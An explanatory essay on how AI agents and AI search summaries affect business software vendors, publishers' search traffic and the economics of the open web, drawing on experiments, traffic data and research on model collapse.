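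If agents can draw good screens, the faults of chat are no longer a reason to keep the screens that software companies design. The remaining reason is that those screens stay the same. The raters judged pages made for a single request, but a clerk who processes 80 invoices a day uses the same screen repeatedly. She knows where every button is, and a new layout each morning would slow her down. An agent could save a layout that works and reuse it for the whole department, but that layout would then be a traditional fixed screen. Evans wonders whether software might move away from "carefully fixed screens and predefined workflows", and says that no one really knows.

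### Support, compliance and someone to blame

In *AI, tools and transformation*, Evans places software on a range from improvised to institutionalised. A small firm that hires five or ten graduates a year can manage with email and a shared spreadsheet. PwC, the accounting firm, hires 3,000 to 4,000 and uses dedicated software, because many people must do the job the same way and mistakes are costly. At that point, Evans writes, a company needs "audit, security, maintenance and accountability". In his view, AI lets the small firm keep its spreadsheet for longer, but there is still a point at which a company needs dedicated software.

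Evans also doubts that most employees would build their own tools if they could. A good divorce lawyer thinks about her clients, and may not notice that software could save her an hour a day. The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted in Willison (2026), says that "most people's problems are not software-shaped", and that most people fail to notice the ones that are. Even an employee with a good idea for handling invoices cannot change how five departments work. Evans thinks the hard part of business software was always finding the problem, designing the solution and persuading a company to adopt it, none of which gets easier when code is cheaper to produce.

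Everlaw, a company in which Andreessen Horowitz invested while Evans worked there, sells software that helps lawyers search documents for a case. Lawyers want a product with a support team and a vendor they can hold responsible, or in Evans's phrase, "a throat to choke". They do not want to assemble the parts from a cloud provider, even though the product is, in a sense, "just a database" with some tools for managing files and users. Buyers in regulated markets demand more. According to the market-research firm IDC (2026), cautious European customers require compliance with European privacy, security and AI law, and guarantees about where data is stored.

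One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, replied to Evans that agents can test and improve audit, security and maintenance, which leaves accountability as the only real protection for software companies. Another answered that the company selling the model could be accountable instead. That seems hard to arrange for payroll. A payroll vendor knows the rules in its program and can spread the cost of keeping them current over thousands of customers. A company selling a general model would have to be accountable for a different home-made program at every customer.

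The vendor's promise gives the buyer only limited protection, because software contracts usually cap what a vendor owes and the employer still has to answer to the tax office. Evans notes that the big AI laboratories now have their own businesses for installing AI in companies, alongside consultancies such as Accenture. A company might therefore pay one of them, instead of a traditional software vendor, to build and maintain its software and take responsibility for it.

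### What software companies could still lose

In April 2026 Salesforce, whose software holds many companies' customer lists, announced a "headless" product, meaning one that agents can use without its screens. Amble notes that most of the underlying APIs had existed for years, and she sees the announcement as a bet that the company's value lies in its data. The bet is risky because, by her account, the screens had done much to keep customers. Sales managers who changed jobs insisted on Salesforce because they were used to it, a habit that agents don't have. The company also charged for each person who used the software.

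Shops and hotels risk losing touch with their customers in the same way. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* that agents are a new kind of layer between people and services, because they generate answers and act for the user, whereas search engines point to pages.

Software vendors would also lose some of their pricing power, because customers could switch without retraining anyone, and AI makes it easier to copy their data to the new software. Vendors can resist by making their APIs, in Amble's words, "painful, gated, incomplete, or economically unattractive", though this works less well as agents get better at using the software through its screens.

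In the Stratechery interview, Thompson suggested that software might last longer than people think, even while investors refuse to value it. He compared this to Microsoft between 2001 and 2015, when it made enormous profits but its share price barely moved. Evans did not commit himself, but said that what a vendor can charge depends on how much the product is worth to the customer and how many competitors it has.

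Websites that sell something can bear the loss of visitors better than those funded by advertising. When an agent reads a guesthouse's page and books a room, the owner still gets a paying guest.

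## The case that the open web will lose the income that sustains it

A recipe site depends on visits for its income, so it loses income when readers get their answers from an AI Overview instead. Many publishers believe that this will eventually damage AI search as well. They argue that AI services use web pages but send back fewer visitors, which reduces the income that pays for those pages. They expect publishers to make fewer pages as a result, and AI answers to get worse.

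The worry predates AI Overviews. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warned that a fall in advertising revenue could threaten sites such as Stack Exchange, the network that includes the programmers' forum Stack Overflow.

### From lost visits to worse answers

Google sent visitors to publishers for two decades but never promised to do so. Tobitt (2026), in *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google*, reports that a US judge rejected a claim by Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, over the traffic and revenue it lost to Google's AI Overviews. In a field experiment, Agarwal and Sen found that an AI Overview reduced organic clicks by 39.8 percent. Links inside the Overviews received only about 8 percent of all clicks, so they replaced few of the lost visits.

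A visit is also worth more to a publisher than the advertising income it brings. Agarwal and Sen point out that a visitor may subscribe, remember the site's name or show the publisher what readers want. A fee for each citation would not replace these benefits.

Some publishers have already cut back as their traffic has fallen. Nicolas Bouliane has made his living since 2020 from All About Berlin, a site of guides to life in the city. In *AI is killing All About Berlin*, Bouliane (2026) writes that the site has lost 75 percent of its traffic, and that he now spends his days preparing for another way to pay his rent instead of writing new guides. Other site owners have told him that they put their work behind a paywall or stopped updating it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90 percent.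 Future, a larger publisher, is cutting staff. *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the UK audience of its technology site Tom's Guide has fallen by 55 percent since before AI Overviews. These cases don't show how much of each fall AI caused.

The last step in the argument, that fewer pages will lead to worse answers, has the least evidence. Bouliane's guides are still online, so AI search can still use them, but they will mislead people once the immigration office changes a form. Xu and colleagues expect AI search to rely more on social media posts as professional sites decline, and they expect its answers to match their sources less well as a result. Their data give little support for the second prediction, because the quality of an Overview's sources had little to do with how faithfully it reported them. A more likely danger is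 that AI search will accurately repeat a bad source.

### Why no AI company has much reason to hold back

Suppose five AI companies each answer a fifth of all questions. One of them shortens its answers so that more people click through to the sources. Some of its users may leave for rivals with fuller answers, and it alone bears that loss. But all five companies can use the pages that those extra visits keep online, so it gets only about a fifth of the benefit.

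Economists call this a tragedy of the commons, and the usual example is overfishing. Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, adapts the mathematics of fisheries to the web. A page survives however many crawlers read it, so what the AI companies use up is the income that pays for the next page. In Peyronnet's model, each company chooses an extraction rate *e*, the share of a page's value that it keeps without sending a visit back. A plain list of links has a rate of 0, and an answer that replaces every visit has a rate of 1. As the rate rises, publishers respond in three ways:

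- Some block the crawlers. A publisher whose work has quality *θ* earns *r*(1 − *e*)*θ* by staying open, where *r* is what search visits pay per unit of quality. By blocking, it earns *ωθ* − *κ*, where *ω* is what subscriptions and licences pay per unit of quality and *κ* is the fixed cost of leaving. Better publishers have more to gain from leaving and pay the same cost, so they leave first.
- Those that stay open have less money for new pages.
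- Some switch to material that dates quickly, such as live data, because AI companies get the most out of pages that last.

Above a certain extraction rate, pages lose their value faster than publishers can afford to replace them, and the stock of useful content shrinks towards zero. A single company that plans for the long run stays below that threshold. With more competitors, even far-sighted companies move closer to it, and if there are enough short-sighted companies, they will all choose a rate of 1. Even users who always prefer a direct answer do best in the long run if the companies stay below the threshold.

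Peyronnet did not fit the model to data. He assumes that publishers' income from visits pays for all new content, so the web in his model cannot survive without that income, though hobbyists would keep writing on the real web. The model also divides queries equally among the companies. In reality, Google supplies most referrals, so it has more to lose from a shrinking web than one of five equal rivals would. But Google could lose users to ChatGPT now, while the damage to the web may take years to appear.

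### What one site stands to lose

A hypothetical site funded by advertising gets 100,000 visits a month. Search brings 60,000 of these visits, half of them from queries that show an AI Overview. The site earns $20 per 1,000 visits, or $2,000 a month, and costs $1,800 a month to run, leaving a profit of $200.

If the site loses 39.8 percent of the 30,000 affected visits, it loses 11,940 visits and about $239. Those visits are about 12 percent of its total, and losing them turns its $200 profit into a loss of about $39.

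The sites in the table differ in running costs and share of visits from search. Each starts with 100,000 visits, and half of its search visits come from queries with an Overview.

| Invented site | Visits from search | Monthly costs | Visits lost | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | $1,800 | 11,940 | $200 | −$39 |
| Lower costs | 60% | $1,200 | 11,940 | $800 | $561 |
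| Mostly regular readers | 20% | $1,800 | 3,980 | $200 | $120 |
| Nearly all from search | 90% | $1,800 | 17,910 | $200 | −$158 |

The sites most at risk have thin profit margins and few readers who visit directly. An owner who starts losing money can stop paying for new articles and keep the old ones online, which costs little. The site may then be profitable for years without publishing anything new.

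By this arithmetic, a site would lose only 39.8 percent of its visits even if every visit came from a search with an Overview, but Bouliane lost 75 percent. Overviews may answer his readers' questions unusually well, people may now ask chatbots instead of searching, or Google may have changed its rankings.

Costs matter as much as visits. If the owner of the original site filled it with AI-written text for $200 a month, the site would still make about $1,561 after the same loss of visits. Falling traffic therefore does the most harm to pages that are expensive to make, regardless of their quality.

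### Which sites depend on visits

Much of the web was never meant to earn advertising money. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) groups websites by how many well-connected sites link to them. The two least-connected groups contain 99 percent of web domains and about 70 percent of the pages in the study. These groups consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, including a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida.

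In the invented example, a visit earns two cents, but a new client may be worth hundreds of dollars to the dog walker. She can therefore gain from a recommendation in an AI answer even if fewer people see her website. The same goes for shops, and for manufacturers whose products an answer names. A government pays for its site out of taxes and may benefit if an AI answer saves it a phone call.

These sites make up most of the web by number, but AI search draws heavily on pages that carry advertising. Xu and colleagues examined the pages that AI Overviews cited for trending US searches in March and April 2026 and found that at least 51 percent carried display advertising. The share was 63 percent for hobbies and leisure, 60 percent for sports and 58 percent for food and drink, but only 29 percent for law and government and 28 percent for health. Some of the pages without advertising belong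 to subscription sites, which also need visitors.

Sites that earn nothing from visits may still need them. Volunteers write Wikipedia and donors fund it, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that such organisations will struggle to attract donations if nobody visits. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's search traffic by about 5 percent, a much smaller loss than the publishers above describe. Charities are also losing visitors to Google's health summaries, according to *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* (McPhee, 2026). *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) points out that AI crawlers also raise costs for non-commercial sites.

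### Whether readers would miss the lost pages

Search advertising also paid for many pages that few people would miss. *One food blogger watched her traffic fall* (Lagidze, 2026) describes a blogger whose monthly page views fell from almost a million to under 200,000. Her posts answered questions as simple as how to cut a banana. If an AI Overview answers that in one sentence, readers save time and lose very little.

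Income from easy pages may have paid for difficult ones. A blogger can use the income from a simple page about bananas to test a recipe six times. The market may not protect the better work either. *Market Design for AI* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI companies prefer representative material, which weakens the incentives of original creators more than those of creators who follow trends.

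Websites were also losing readers and advertisers to social platforms long before AI Overviews appeared. In the searches that Xu and colleagues studied, half of the links on the first page of results led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14 percent of the links in AI Overviews. Other websites therefore got a larger share of the links in AI Overviews than in the ordinary results, though few people click on them there.

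Defenders of AI can add that it also produces new material for everyone, including mathematical results. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) acknowledges this and suggests a comparison with fertiliser companies. AI certainly makes a guide cheaper to write, but it does less to reduce the cost of testing a recipe or finding out what the immigration office now requires.

### Whether AI models need new human writing

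Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. New models therefore train partly on the output of older ones. Some people expect this to cause "model collapse", in which each generation of models is worse than the last.

The best-known evidence comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text. When they included 10 percent of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

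Rare knowledge disappears first. If a fact appears once in a million sentences, a sample of 100,000 will probably not include it. A later model trained only on that sample cannot learn the fact or pass it on.

AI companies don't throw away the old web each time they train a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when AI text replaces the original training data and when it is added to that data. Language models got worse only when the original data was replaced. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in the research. They concluded that the catastrophic versions depend on unrealistic assumptions, though the threat to rare content is real. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who think that keeping the old data only delays collapse.

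AI-generated text can even be useful for training models. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models. With a lot of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on ordinary web text alone. Rephrased text alone had no such advantage, and models trained only on AI-written textbooks did notably worse. In mathematics and programming, models can also generate their own training material, because a computer can check the answers (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

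But rephrasing an old guide to Berlin cannot reveal that a form has changed. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) distinguishes this problem of outdated information from the loss of rare knowledge. In one experiment, simple models trained only on text from earlier models lost 80 percent of the rare words in a book by Darwin within 12 generations. They kept about half of those words when each generation's training text included 10 percent fresh human text, and 86 percent when it included 50 percent.

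In another experiment, Le invented 2,000 people and moved some of them to new cities between generations of models. When 40 percent moved each time and 30 percent of the training text was new, models that built on their predecessors gave an outdated city for 21 percent of the people. Models trained entirely on new text did so for at most 3 percent.

Le also models the people who write the new text. Suppose that finding something out takes a person effort equal to 30 percent of the value of the right answer. People then prefer to ask the AI as long as it is right more than 70 percent of the time. As more of them ask, fewer discover and write down anything new, and the AI's accuracy falls to 70 percent. If the effort is the same for everyone, people end up no better off than without the AI. If they can easily check its answers against the world, accuracy settles at about 93 percent. Le tested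 this only in simulations.

Together, these studies indicate that a general collapse is unlikely, because AI companies can keep their archives of human text. The companies still need people to report what has changed and to write about obscure subjects, but that writing doesn't have to appear on the open web. Shumailov and colleagues expect data about people's interactions with AI to become more valuable, and companies can also pay for private material. If a user tells a chatbot that the immigration office rejected her old form, the chatbot's owner may learn the sort of fact that Bouliane used to publish, but nobody else can look it up.

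## Whether AI is reducing visits to websites

Nicolas Bouliane's site about Berlin lost 75 percent of its traffic as AI search spread, but other changes in those years could also have contributed to the drop. Measuring AI's effect requires comparing people who see AI answers with similar people who don't, or pages exposed to AI answers with similar pages that aren't, as several studies have now done. AI Overviews clearly reduce clicks on the searches where they appear, but their effect on a website's total visits is smaller and varies widely between sites.

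### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

The best evidence is the randomised experiment that Agarwal and Sen describe in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Chrome users in the United States through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Each participant installed a browser extension for two weeks, which assigned them at random to one of three groups:

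- 396 people saw Google's results as usual.
- 374 people saw the results without AI Overviews. The extension deleted each Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

More than 95 percent of the people in the first two groups noticed no change to Google or were unsure, so they had little reason to behave differently. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026) also reports outcomes that the researchers registered in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

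When Google produced no Overview, there was nothing for the extension to hide, and the two groups clicked at about the same rate (0.63 and 0.66 organic clicks per search). Google produced an Overview for about 42 percent of searches, and on those the groups' click rates differed widely. The table gives the figures from the April draft and from the June revision, which PPC Land summarises. The researchers calculated the percentages in the last column from unrounded numbers.

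| Searches with an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden | Effect of the Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, April | 0.38 | 0.61 | 38% fewer |
| Organic clicks per search, June | 0.37 | 0.62 | 39.8% fewer |
| Searches with no organic click, April | 72% | 54% | 33% more |
| Searches with no organic click, June | 73% | 54% | 34.5% more |

The 39.8 percent drop in clicks is relative to the number people made when they saw no Overview. Hiding the Overviews therefore raised clicks by about two-thirds. The 34.5 percent rise in zero-click searches is relative to a starting rate of 54 percent, so about 19 more searches in every hundred ended without an organic click.

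Both figures also exclude searches without an Overview. Across all searches in the April draft, people made 0.52 organic clicks per search with Overviews and 0.64 without them. By that measure, Overviews reduced these users' organic clicks by about 19 percent, roughly half the headline figure.

The loss came almost entirely from searches where the AI Overview was at the top of the page. Hiding it there raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Press accounts report this as an 88 percent increase, which is equivalent to a 47 percent drop when the Overview is shown. Overviews lower on the page had no measurable effect. But Google chooses the position, so people may have been asking different kinds of questions in the searches where the Overview appeared lower.

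The results also varied by type of search. In the June revision, hiding Overviews added an average of 0.26 clicks per informational search, such as a question about visas. The researchers found no clear effect for searches aimed at finding a particular site or buying something, but they had fewer of those to study. A site that answers questions therefore has more to lose than a shop whose customers search for it by name.

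Clicks on ads did not change, but people clicked on so few that the study could have missed a small effect. People with and without Overviews both rated their overall satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that Overviews divert visits without improving the experience. However, the survey is an imprecise measure of convenience, since a person who saves ten seconds on each of 40 searches may not give Google a higher score two weeks later.

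The experiment has other limits. It covered only desktop computers, while many people search on phones. It also compared Google's current page with the same page without the Overview. If Google removed Overviews, it might put something else at the top, such as a short extract from one website, which could also reduce clicks.

Agarwal and Sen treat the results from the AI Mode group as exploratory. Many people in that group removed the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed were probably the ones who disliked AI Mode least. A conversation is also hard to compare with a search because it may contain several questions. They counted each conversation as one search, which if anything makes clicks per search look too high. The people who stayed still made only 0.36 clicks per search in the June revision, against 0.53 in the group that used Google as usual. They also rated their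 satisfaction more than a point lower. These results suggest that AI Mode reduces visits more than Overviews do, but they aren't reliable enough to estimate by how much.

### Other measurements of clicks

Records of ordinary browsing also link AI Overviews to fewer clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. The researchers, from the Pew Research Center, used a panel that is more representative of the country than a group of paid volunteers. People clicked on an ordinary result after 8 percent of visits to pages with an Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with an Overview and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

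The difference remained when the researchers controlled for the length and wording of each query and for each person's habits. They don't claim that Overviews caused it, because the searches that produce an Overview may still be about different things from those that don't. They retrieved the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one retrieved.

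In the Pew data, about 1 percent of visits to a page with an Overview led to a click on a source that it cited. This roughly agrees with Agarwal and Sen's finding that links inside Overviews get 8 percent of clicks, because Pew's figure is a share of all visits, most of which led to no click. If eight visits in a hundred lead to a click on an ordinary result and one leads to a click on a cited source, the cited sources get about 11 percent of the clicks.

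The search-marketing firm Ahrefs reported a larger loss, of 58 percent, in February 2026, up from 34.5 percent the previous April. According to PPC Land, that figure covers only top-ranking pages. Those pages also lost the most clicks in the experiment, so the figure overstates the loss for websites in general. Ahrefs did not assign Overviews at random either, so its figure may include the effects of other changes to Google.

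UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that as many as 68 percent of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website. SparkToro, an audience-research company, calculated the figure from Similarweb data. AI does not account for all of these searches, because people have always used Google to check the weather, find a phone number or correct their spelling without visiting a website. In the experiment, half of all searches ended without an organic click when the extension hid the Overviews, compared with 60 percent when it did not.

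### Why Wikipedia lost only about 5 percent

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the effect of Overviews on visits to Wikipedia. Google made Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but had not yet done so in Germany or France when their data ended that December. They therefore compared about half a million English articles with their German versions, and repeated the comparison with French. This largely cancels out events that draw readers to an article in every language, such as a celebrity's death.

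After May 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and 4.82 percent relative to the French ones. The researchers estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

This is far less than 39.8 percent, mainly because few of the visits in the Wikipedia data came from searches with an Overview. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, some of its search visits come from Bing and other engines, and Google showed Overviews for only some queries in 2024. Suppose 40 percent of search visits came from the United States, 90 percent of those came through Google, a third of those searches produced an Overview, and each Overview reduced clicks by 40 percent. Search visits would then fall by 4.8 percent. The one-third is a guess, but the calculation shows that both studies could be measuring the same effect.

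Wikipedia may also be unusual, because Overviews cite it often and some readers probably want the full article whatever the summary contains. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that people who volunteer for a browser experiment may be more active searchers than most.

Their estimate is less certain than the experimental one. An earlier version of the paper estimated a fall of about 15 percent, which Xu and colleagues still cite. In the current version, a comparison with Japanese articles shows a fall of 16.5 percent, but the researchers give it less weight because it covers only a few months and Japanese readers differ more from English-speaking ones. The main result also assumes that, without Overviews, visits in the different languages would have followed the same trend. If the gap between languages changed for unrelated reasons by more than about 40 percent of its largest change before the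 rollout, the researchers could no longer rule out that Overviews had no effect.

Google now shows AI Overviews in many more countries and for nearly half of all queries. A similar study of 2026 would probably find a larger loss of visits, but it would be hard to find a language edition to compare with because Google had introduced Overviews in Germany too by then.

### What happens when people use ChatGPT

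A chatbot can reduce visits to websites by sending few people to them itself or by leading its users to search Google less. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examines both effects using US desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025, when OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT.

People visited an outside website from 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions and from 31.1 percent of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74 percent of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it that the researchers could detect, compared with under 10 percent for Google. Sessions and queries are different units, however, and someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a cover letter has no reason to visit a website. The gap therefore reflects how people use the two services and doesn't measure how often either one keeps someone from visiting a website they would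 otherwise have visited.

The visits that ChatGPT did send went disproportionately to reference works, academic sites and online tools. Advertising-funded sites' share of visits from ChatGPT was 27.5 percentage points lower than their share of visits from Google. This difference matters more as ChatGPT grows. OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google, counting only requests for which ChatGPT searched the web.

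It is harder to establish whether ChatGPT reduces Google searches. Households that became regular ChatGPT users searched more at first, but after 20 to 30 weeks they made about 39 percent fewer searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo than before, relative to households that started later. ChatGPT may not have caused the drop, because people choose when to start using it. Someone who starts during a job hunt, for example, would search a lot for a few weeks and then stop, with or without ChatGPT.

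Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a change OpenAI made on February 5, 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. They compared 945 households that used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini chatbot but not ChatGPT. The first group used ChatGPT slightly more after the change, but its conventional searches did not change on average. The margin of error is nearly four searches a week in either direction, so a modest rise or fall remains possible.

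Households that had searched little before the change did make 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 36 percent. This result needs some caution because the same households added only about one ChatGPT session every nine weeks. To explain the fall, each extra session would have to replace more than 30 searches. A better explanation may be that sessions they would have had anyway replaced more searches once ChatGPT could look things up. Some of the difference may also be due to chance.

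Press reports of this research often give a larger effect. PPC Land reported in July that access to ChatGPT's search feature reduced conventional searches by 9.4 percent, and by 17 percent after 20 weeks. Those numbers come from an earlier version of the paper, which had a different title and comparison group. They are not in the November version.

#### Earlier evidence on chatbots

*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,041 people who took up chatbots in the first year after ChatGPT's release. The number of searches they made barely changed for about 20 weeks, then fell by more than a fifth. They asked search engines fewer questions, but searched for brands and websites by name no less often. At the time, nearly all chatbots answered from their training data and gave no links, so people who wanted a website still needed a search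 engine. Chatbots that can search the web may replace more searches, but they can also send visitors to websites.

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Beyond Search*. They followed 4,394 people who started using chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. These people then visited more distinct websites and, for a while, searched more. In a separate group of 308 volunteers, people visited about 21 sites in browsing sessions where they used both a chatbot and a search engine, compared with 17 when they used only search and 6 when they used only a chatbot.

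The findings of Gholami and colleagues conflict less with those of Padilla and colleagues than they appear to. Gholami and colleagues followed people for 12 weeks after adoption, and the fall in searches that Padilla and colleagues found began at around week 20. Shi and colleagues later observed an early rise followed by a fall in the same households. A person can also open more sites while making fewer visits overall. Opening 20 sites once each makes 20 visits, while opening five sites ten times each makes 50.

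Gholami and colleagues also cannot tell whether the chatbot caused the wider browsing. They suggest that the kind of task may explain both the chatbot use and the browsing. Someone planning a trip to Japan will probably use every tool available and visit many sites, while someone converting pounds to kilograms will do neither. But sessions with a chatbot and no search engine were rare, which shows that chatbots have not simply replaced the web for the people who use them.

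### Search's share, search visits and total visits

News stories about publishers' traffic use three different measures, often without distinguishing them: the share of a site's page views that comes from search, the number of page views from search, and the number of page views from all sources.

For example, suppose a publisher gets 1 million page views a month, 21 percent of them from search, and a year later the share is 12 percent. If the total is still 1 million, page views from search have fallen from 210,000 to 120,000, a loss of 43 percent. But if the publisher has started a popular newsletter and the total has grown to 1.75 million, 12 percent is still 210,000, so page views from search haven't fallen. Southern (2026) makes the same point in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*.

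The shares in this example are real figures from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of publishers, and compare North America in the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, adds that search's share fell by 20 percentage points in Central Asia and that overall traffic held steady, so a smaller share does mean fewer visits from search. Other Chartbeat data confirm this, with page views from Google Search down 40 percent from a year earlier (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*).

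Publishers have kept their total traffic up with readers who arrive by routes other than search. In Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026), the share of page views on news sites that came from another page on the same site rose from about 38 percent in 2024 to 41 percent. Visits from emails, messages and apps that leave no record of their origin rose from 7 percent of traffic to 10 percent across Chartbeat's network. Some of this increase occurred because search's share fell, which raises the share of every other source, but Southern reports that the number of visits from these sources also grew.

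ChatGPT has replaced little of the traffic that publishers have lost from search. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* reports that page views from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, but that chatbots still accounted for less than 1 percent of publishers' referrals.

Total traffic on Chartbeat's network fell by 6 percent between 2024 and 2025. In *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated*, Chartbeat cites the news cycle as a reason, since 2024 had major elections in several large countries and 2025 was quieter. It also calls search "the one channel that's actually broken".

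Some evidence doesn't fit this description. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds in Semrush data that direct visits to large news publishers also fell after May 2024. A reader who types in a newspaper's address doesn't see an AI Overview on the way, so those publishers must also have been losing readers for other reasons, such as social video or fatigue with the news. The same causes may explain some of their lost search visits.

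*Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026) reports SparkToro's estimate that visits to the million most popular websites fell by 12.2 percent between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026. Because more people are online, visits per person fell further, by 29.2 percent. AI may have contributed to the decline, but so may the growth of apps and the fact that the Covid pandemic was still raising traffic in 2022. A revision to the number of internet users may also explain part of the fall in visits per person, but not the fall in total visits.

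### Large and small sites

Small publishers have lost a larger share of their search traffic than big ones. The table shows how visits from search engines to Chartbeat's clients changed over two years, according to Axios.

| Size of publisher | Daily page views | Change in visits from search |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
| Large | More than 100,000 | −22% |

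A well-known newspaper has readers who search for it by name, and AI answers do little to replace those searches. A small site about houseplants depends more on strangers who ask Google why their plants' leaves are turning yellow. Small sites may also have lost more visits because of changes to Google's rankings, and the effects of those changes and of AI can't be separated in these figures. Even Chartbeat's small clients are publishers that pay to measure their audience, so the figures don't cover most hobbyists' sites.

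Padilla and colleagues found a similar pattern before AI Overviews existed. They ranked websites by visits and divided total traffic into quarters. Seven sites received the top quarter, and about 4.5 million shared the bottom quarter. According to UCLA Anderson Review, traffic to the bottom quarter fell by 41.8 percent among people who had adopted chatbots, while the 500 largest sites had no measurable loss. Stack Overflow was an exception among well-known sites, because chatbots were already good at answering programmers' questions.

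By late 2026, large sites were less protected from losing search traffic. The media company Ziff Davis said its organic referrals from Google had fallen by about 37 percent (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Search referrals fell even at Reddit, one of the sites AI Overviews cite most, by more than 1 million a week in October, according to Rijo (2026) in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. Reddit's advertising revenue still grew, which would be hard for a small site with few regular users.

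Earlier, Reddit communities had gained comments and contributors when Google's AI Overviews began to draw on them, according to research by Zhang and colleagues cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan. People will still visit a forum to join a discussion, but they have little reason to visit a page that contains only an answer once Google shows them that answer.

### Google's reply

Google disputes that it is sending websites fewer visitors. In August 2025 Liz Reid, who runs its search business, wrote that the volume of clicks was "relatively stable" and that reports of steep declines relied on flawed methods. She had also argued that the clicks people make after reading an Overview are higher quality. Google had already rejected the Pew findings because of their method and choice of queries.

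Total clicks could be stable, as Reid says, even if every Overview reduces clicks, because people may be searching more. For example, if people go from 100 searches with an average of 0.6 clicks each to 125 searches with an average of 0.48, the total is still 60 clicks. The total can also stay stable while many clicks shift from small publishers to forums and big brands.

There is limited evidence that more searching makes up for lost visits. People in Agarwal and Sen's experiment searched about as often with Overviews as without them, although its two weeks were too short to observe new habits. A report by the data company Datos, cited in MediaPost's *Search Is Alive*, found that traditional search on US desktop computers was flat or slightly declining in early 2026. Searches may still be growing on phones or in other countries, and Google is best placed to know whether they are.

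When Reid wrote, some outside data supported her claim. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported that month that search's share of traffic to major news publishers had remained stable. That figure combined Google Search with Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, so a gain in one could have offset a loss in the other. Chartbeat's later figures are much clearer, with page views from Google Search falling by 34 percent and those from Discover by 15 percent between December 2024 and December 2025. Reid's statement may have been accurate for clicks across the whole web in mid-2025, but it does not match what these publishers experienced then or since.

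In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested the claim that Overviews mostly remove worthless clicks. If that is true, clicks made without Overviews should be worse on average. The researchers compared how often people returned to Google with the back button, how often they left a site within ten seconds and how long they stayed, and found no difference between people with and without Overviews. They did not measure purchases or subscriptions, so Overviews might still send more buyers in some cases, but Google would need to publish evidence of that.

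Google also points out that Overviews don't appear on every search and are comparatively rare for news. This defence was stronger in early 2025, before Google extended Overviews to more kinds of search. UCLA Anderson Review cites Semrush data showing that informational queries made up 91 percent of the searches that produced Overviews in January 2025, but only 57 percent in October. The same article reports that the marketing agency Seer Interactive found a 41 percent fall in clicks even on queries without an Overview. This could mean that something besides Overviews is reducing clicks, or that people now take their easier questions to chatbots.

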